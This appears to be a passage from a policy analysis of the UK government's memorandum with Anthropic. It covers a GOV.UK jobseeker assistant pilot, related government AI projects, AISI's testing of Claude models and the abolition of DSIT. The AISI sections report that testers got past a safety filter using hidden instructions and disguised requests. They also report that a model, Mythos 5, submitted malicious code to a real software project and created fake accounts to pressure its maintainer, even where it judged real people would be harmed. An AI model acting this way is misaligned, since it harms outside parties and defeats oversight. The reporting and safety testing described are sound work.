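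By early December 2026 GDS does not appear to have published the final report, the number of people who took part or a decision on whether to expand the assistant. DSIT had promised go/no-go gates for the project, so someone should have made a decision at the end of the pilot, though the break-up of DSIT in July may have delayed it. A national service is not yet overdue by the later of DSIT's two timetables. In August 2025 the UK government wrote that it could roll the technology out from late 2027.

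The roadmap has no entry for launching a jobseeker assistant. Its next agentic project is an upgrade to GOV.UK Chat, due in March 2027. The upgrade would guide users towards fuller answers, begin showing them within seconds and let GDS add "further agentic capabilities over time". Kowalczyk writes in *Actions, skills and modes* that AI Studio has also been working with the GOV.UK Chat team on an agent for tasks with several steps, such as starting a business or becoming a parent. GDS therefore seems to be moving its agentic work into GOV.UK Chat. That would be a reasonable use of a pilot, but GOV.UK Chat is not the national jobseekers' service that DSIT set out to test, and it is unclear what part Anthropic's engineers now play.

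### What a chatbot's results can tell us about an agent

Some of what GDS learned from GOV.UK Chat should apply to a jobseeker assistant, which also has to explain the rules on benefits and training. GOV.UK Chat does that fairly accurately. In the pilots, people were willing to ask a government AI questions, and they liked having a link to check the answer against. GDS can also reuse much of its work on blocking misuse.

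Advice is harder to check than factual answers. GDS lists among GOV.UK Chat's safeguards that it "does not attempt to provide advice", while Anthropic described the jobseeker assistant as going beyond answering questions and guiding people through government processes. A marker can compare an answer about apprenticeship pay with the page it came from, but a career plan could get every fact right and still be bad for the person who follows it. To judge the plans, GDS would need to have experienced careers advisers mark them and ask users months later whether the plans had worked.

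The GOV.UK Chat pilots also provide almost no evidence about memory, because the average user asked between two and four questions and the tool filters out personal details. Such short exchanges can't show whether an assistant used for weeks would forget that a user can't work evenings, or keep recommending part-time jobs after the user's childcare has changed. People seem to want help with their own cases. Members of the public commented on GDS's posts about GOV.UK Chat with questions about their own visa applications and council tax bills, and GDS had to remove personal details from at least one comment.

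Mistakes can do more harm when an assistant acts for a user than when it only answers questions, and one mistake can lead to another. An assistant might have to understand what a user wants, choose a suitable course, check that the user qualifies, check the effect on benefits and submit the application. If it got each step right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The 90% comes from GOV.UK Chat's answers and is only illustrative, as nobody has published a rate for the steps of a job search. Users would catch some mistakes, and the agent Kowalczyk describes is designed to review its own work as it goes. Still, accuracy that is acceptable in a chatbot could be far too low for an agent that submits applications.

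An agent's permissions need testing as well as its answers. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, Downs compares AI agents to the tutors and charity workers whom people already ask to advise them or act for them, and stresses that an agent would act only with the user's permission. GOV.UK Chat takes no actions, so its pilots could not show whether users understand what they have permitted an agent to do, or whether the agent does only that.

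It is even harder to establish whether the assistant helps people find work. Many jobseekers find work without it, so GDS would need a comparison group. Suppose 30% of young jobseekers normally find a job within three months and the assistant raises that to 35%, which would be a worthwhile gain for a cheap service. Researchers would need about 1,400 people with the assistant and 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial the size of GOV.UK Chat's app pilot, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a gain of about ten percentage points. Researchers would also have to follow people for months, and Murray expected the jobseeker pilot to end within weeks of its start. Even a published report would therefore probably have included little evidence about employment.

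### Other government AI projects for jobseekers

The government announced several more AI projects for jobseekers in 2026, and it has not linked any of them to Anthropic's pilot.

The tool closest in design to the GOV.UK pilot came from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the jobcentres. In June 2026, Starmer announced an "AI jobs tool" to help people who are out of work find suitable jobs and write CVs (*Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*). DWP would test the assistant for three months, offering career advice at any hour, according to The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* (2026). Starmer did not name a supplier or mention the GOV.UK pilot, although the two tools would do much the same job. Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, welcomed DWP's plan but warned that people furthest from work still need face-to-face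 support.

DWP's tool is part of a combined jobs and careers service that the department planned to launch in England in October 2026, according to its roadmap page, *Jobs and careers service*. The homepage and a first set of tools were live by June. *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026) describes how the designers tested two versions of the homepage. One led with products, such as a CV builder. The other led with statements that jobseekers might recognise, such as "I've applied for so many jobs and I'm not getting anywhere", and sent each person to the tools most likely to help. The second worked much better, a finding that would help anyone writing the opening questions of a GOV.UK assistant. DWP's designers were already working with GDS on branding and illustrations, but they did not mention the jobseeker pilot.

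The two schemes in Barnsley, a South Yorkshire town that the government is using as a test site for AI, mainly provide training. The government announced them on 25 August in *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training*. Jobcentres refer people to the Getting Job Ready with AI pilot, which teaches them to use AI tools to search for jobs, improve a CV and practise interview questions. The other scheme, AI Career Launchpad, costs more than £400,000 and combines six months of training with paid work placements. Its first learners are due to start in early 2027. The government named Cisco, Microsoft, Google and Adobe, but not Anthropic, among the companies supporting its work in the town.

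The Liverpool project is more ambitious. On 20 November the government agreed a 12-month partnership between the Liverpool City Region and its own in-house AI engineers, the Incubator for AI (i.AI). From January 2027 the engineers will work inside the combined authority and its six councils, initially on tools for people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work and education or at risk of it. They will explore whether combining records from different public services could let local advisers see earlier who needs help. The Cabinet Office promised that trained professionals, not the AI, would decide what support each young person gets, and that the partners would agree data-sharing terms before using any personal information. The Cabinet Office presented the project as part of its response to the Milburn Report on young people outside work and education, and did not credit the GOV.UK pilot.

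Liverpool's tools will be for advisers as well as jobseekers, so they need not duplicate the GOV.UK assistant. The overlap with DWP's assistant is harder to justify. The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), which reviewed a set of AI projects including GOV.UK Chat, criticised departments for repeatedly doing similar work in parallel. It also found that projects were slow to expand beyond their pilots, partly because teams struggled to show value early on. It announced a move to fewer, larger projects, giving AI tutoring and medical scans as examples, and did not mention the jobseeker assistant. GDS has now run a careers pilot with the same age group that i.AI will start with in Liverpool. If GDS published the results before January, the engineers in Liverpool could build on them.

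## What was done under the memorandum's other headings, and what happened when DSIT was abolished

Anthropic called the GOV.UK assistant one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT, but named no others. The best-documented work under the remaining headings is AISI's testing of Claude, which began before Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum. Ministers and Anthropic have said much less publicly about science, infrastructure, start-ups and the Economic Index.

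### AISI's testing of Claude

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and also attacks the safeguards meant to stop people misusing those abilities. It says it attacks safeguards to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.

The fullest account of that work with Claude is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published seven months after the signing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of a filter that looks for attempts to trick Claude into giving harmful answers. They did some of this testing before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filter, its internal scores, and copies of Claude with some or all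 of the protections removed. Testers could then develop an attack on an unprotected model and refine it against each added layer of defence.

The testers found several ways past the filter. Some attacks used hidden instructions or false claims, and others disguised harmful requests so that the filter did not detect them. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, but in one case it restructured the safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. Anthropic had little reason to invent flaws in its own product, but it gave no success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Claude became.

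This work did not depend on the memorandum. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had been collaborating with the two institutes "over the past year", and it credited the tests to its separate agreements with them. CAISI ran the same kind of tests for the American government, which had no part in the memorandum.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged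 16.

The model completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. AISI also cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Because the evaluation found an ability rather than a fault in the safeguards, AISI advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

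### The July 2026 incident and the loss of early access

In July 2026 an AISI cyber test affected people outside the test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A person rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

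AISI stopped the relevant tests and published an investigation. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), reports that AISI was also adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its own monitoring.

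To find out why the model had behaved as it did, AISI researchers then recreated the original test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that no real people would be harmed therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic carried out its own analysis of the incident.

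By the time AISI published that study, it had lost pre-release access to some of Anthropic's newer models. In September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), said the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had reversed that decision by 12 October.

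The American request may also explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, since a US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Ticong pointed out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The July incident is another possible reason, because Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after it.

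Whatever the reason, AISI did not check Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had particular cause to. In Anthropic's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's test had helped to expose the problem, but AISI could not verify the improvement before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards.

The memorandum's clause on safety research promises continued collaboration, not early access, so Anthropic did not break it by withholding the model. Stronger wording might not have helped much. Google DeepMind's memorandum does promise AISI priority access, but it is also non-binding, and a British memorandum cannot stop the White House from asking an American company to wait.

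The latest official statement on the relationship is in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an exchange between an MP and a Foreign Office minister. Elmore, the minister, wrote on 3 December that AISI had "strong relationships" with developers including Anthropic and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. Elmore named no models, so it is unclear from the answer whether AISI regained early access to Claude after the American reversal.

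### Science, infrastructure, start-ups and the Economic Index

One documented decision on science limited collaboration. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research. The news that he was joining Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. Two days later, Onwurah wrote to Narayan in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that holding both positions created "a clear conflict of interest".

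Clifford decided on 6 September to give up the ARIA post but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Under the conditions set out in the science minister's reply to Onwurah (McDonald 2026), Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic during those two months, and ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships. This temporarily ruled out one obvious way of putting the science clause into practice, though it does not mean that the two organisations had been planning a partnership. The appointment came more than 18 months after Kyle signed the memorandum, so it is not evidence about why he signed it.

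Anthropic's *Partnerships*, a list of its announcements, includes a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. The science clause in the British memorandum does not specify a sum.

The British government found out in June 2026 how little control it had over the supply chain, when a US order suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, so at least one British body had access by then.

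The memorandum did not secure access to AI models, if that is part of "securing the supply chain for advanced AI". Anthropic could hardly have guaranteed access, because it has to obey American export orders. It could have discussed with DSIT how British services would cope with an interruption, but neither side has reported such a discussion in the announcements and answers about their collaboration.

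In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic named two fast-growing British start-ups, incident.io and Wordsmith, as customers, alongside larger businesses such as the advertising group WPP. It also said it was giving students at the London School of Economics access to Claude. Both fit the memorandum's broad aim of supporting the innovation economy, but Anthropic did not credit either to the memorandum. It presented the start-ups as part of its work with British business, and listed the London School of Economics with education projects in Iceland and Rwanda. Anthropic would probably have sought these customers and partners without the memorandum, since it was doing the same kind of work in other countries.

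Neither that announcement nor Narayan's March 2026 answer on deliverables mentions the Economic Index, though both would have been natural places to report that the government was using it. A citation in an official report would, on its own, be weak evidence that the memorandum had made a difference, because civil servants can read Anthropic's published research without an agreement. Better evidence would be a British analysis that Anthropic produced at DSIT's request, or a policy that ministers changed because of the data.

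### The question about measurable deliverables

On 9 March 2026 an MP asked DSIT whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memorandums. Narayan, the minister, replied nine days later without saying yes or no. The reply referred the MP to the published agreements for their "full details" and gave examples of current work. Anthropic was developing the GOV.UK assistant, OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice, and AISI was researching risks with the companies. Narayan added that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities before releasing their models.

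The published text of Anthropic's memorandum contains no measurable deliverables, so if that text is complete, DSIT and Anthropic did not agree any in the memorandum.

The government and Anthropic may still have agreed deliverables elsewhere. The unpublished agreement for the GOV.UK pilot is the most likely place, since a project with outside engineers and a planned end date would normally have tasks to complete. AISI's separate agreement with Anthropic might also set out which models the institute can test and when. Narayan was asked only about deliverables under the memorandums, so did not have to mention either agreement.

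The answer also does not show that the memorandums caused the work. Narayan described the examples as things the government was doing with "these firms", which could include projects that began before the signing or that a company had won in a competition. In the same month, DSIT told UKTN that it had run no trials under OpenAI's memorandum, while Narayan was citing OpenAI's work with another department. Both statements can be true, but an MP could easily have concluded that the work resulted from the memorandum.

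The closest thing to a measured result in Narayan's answer is the "dozens" of fixed vulnerabilities. Narayan did not give a figure for each company or say how serious the flaws were. Fixing a flaw before release still definitely benefits the public, and Anthropic's September 2025 account describes some of the repairs. The credit belongs mainly to AISI's existing partnership with Anthropic, which the memorandum promised to continue.

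### Why the government broke up DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, soon after becoming Prime Minister. He also dismissed Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and made Narayan AI minister in the Cabinet Office, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported.

The UK government argued in its fact sheet that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" and should be managed alongside the policies they affect. It moved AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, where it expected faster progress. A new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office would drive the overall strategy. Science went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so that one department could support firms from early research to expansion.

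The government justified moving GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport by citing the close connection between culture and technology. That is a reasonable argument for joining broadcasting and social media policy, but a weak one for having a culture department run the website where people apply for benefits.

The Institute for Government opposed the break-up. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop wrote that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to influence the rest of government, but argued that it was starting to overcome this and needed stronger backing from the Prime Minister. The change also separated AI policy from GDS. Dunlop doubted that moving AI policy to the centre of government would speed up AI adoption, because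 GDS had struggled to change public services when it was in the Cabinet Office.

The separation of AI policy from GDS matters most for the jobseeker assistant, which needs both. The Cabinet Office can decide that AI assistants are a priority, but GDS has the app, the developers and the results of the pilot. A decision that DSIT could once have made internally may now need the agreement of two departments. The arrangement could still work if the Prime Minister's taskforce settles disagreements between them.

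### Who holds the memorandum and the pilot

The fact sheet does not mention the memorandum or the assistant. The new division of responsibilities nevertheless gives a fairly good idea of where the memorandum's subjects went:

| Subject of the memorandum | Likely home since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Online information and services | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, through GDS; Cabinet Office for wider AI adoption |
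| Safety research | Cabinet Office, through AISI |
| Science | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| AI supply chain and infrastructure | Unclear |
| Start-ups | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Economic Index | Probably the Cabinet Office, as part of AI strategy |

The Cabinet Office is the department most likely to hold the memorandum now. It took over AI strategy and AISI, and Narayan, who had answered Parliament's questions about the AI memorandums at DSIT, now works there. But it does not control every subject the memorandum covers. If Anthropic proposed a science project, for example, the business department would probably have to lead it.

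The pilot's position is clearer, because GDS, which ran it, kept responsibility for it after moving to the culture department. Murray, who had told Parliament about the pilot in March, became a minister in that department, whose responsibilities included digital transformation. The unpublished agreement under which Anthropic supplied its engineers is harder to trace. If it was a binding contract and was still running in July, some department must have taken over DSIT's duties under it, most likely the culture department.

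The boundary between the departments is already hard to follow. Dunlop wrote that i.AI, the team behind the Liverpool project for young jobseekers, was part of GDS, which would put it in the culture department. But Narayan agreed the project in November, and the Cabinet Office announced it with the backing of the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Either i.AI had moved or the Cabinet Office was directing work by another department's engineers. i.AI and the Liverpool City Region, the partners in the project, signed a new memorandum with each other.

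The government does not appear to have said whether it has kept, renewed or replaced its memorandum with Anthropic. Nothing in the text suggests that it lapsed. It has no end date and names the UK government as a party, with DSIT in brackets, and a change of department does not cancel a government's statement of intent. Either side could carry on without signing anything, and nobody had to transfer the memorandum formally because it created no legal rights or duties.

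Since July, ministers have described the government's relationship with Anthropic without mentioning the memorandum. Narayan's September statement on AI incidents and Elmore's December answer about Anthropic both covered AISI's work with developers, but neither referred to the memorandum. Both were about safety, and AISI has its own partnership with the company, so the omissions do not suggest that the government has dropped the agreement. The government's paperwork may be out of date. AISI's web page for its October study of Mythos 5 still described the institute as part of DSIT, three months after Burnham abolished the department.
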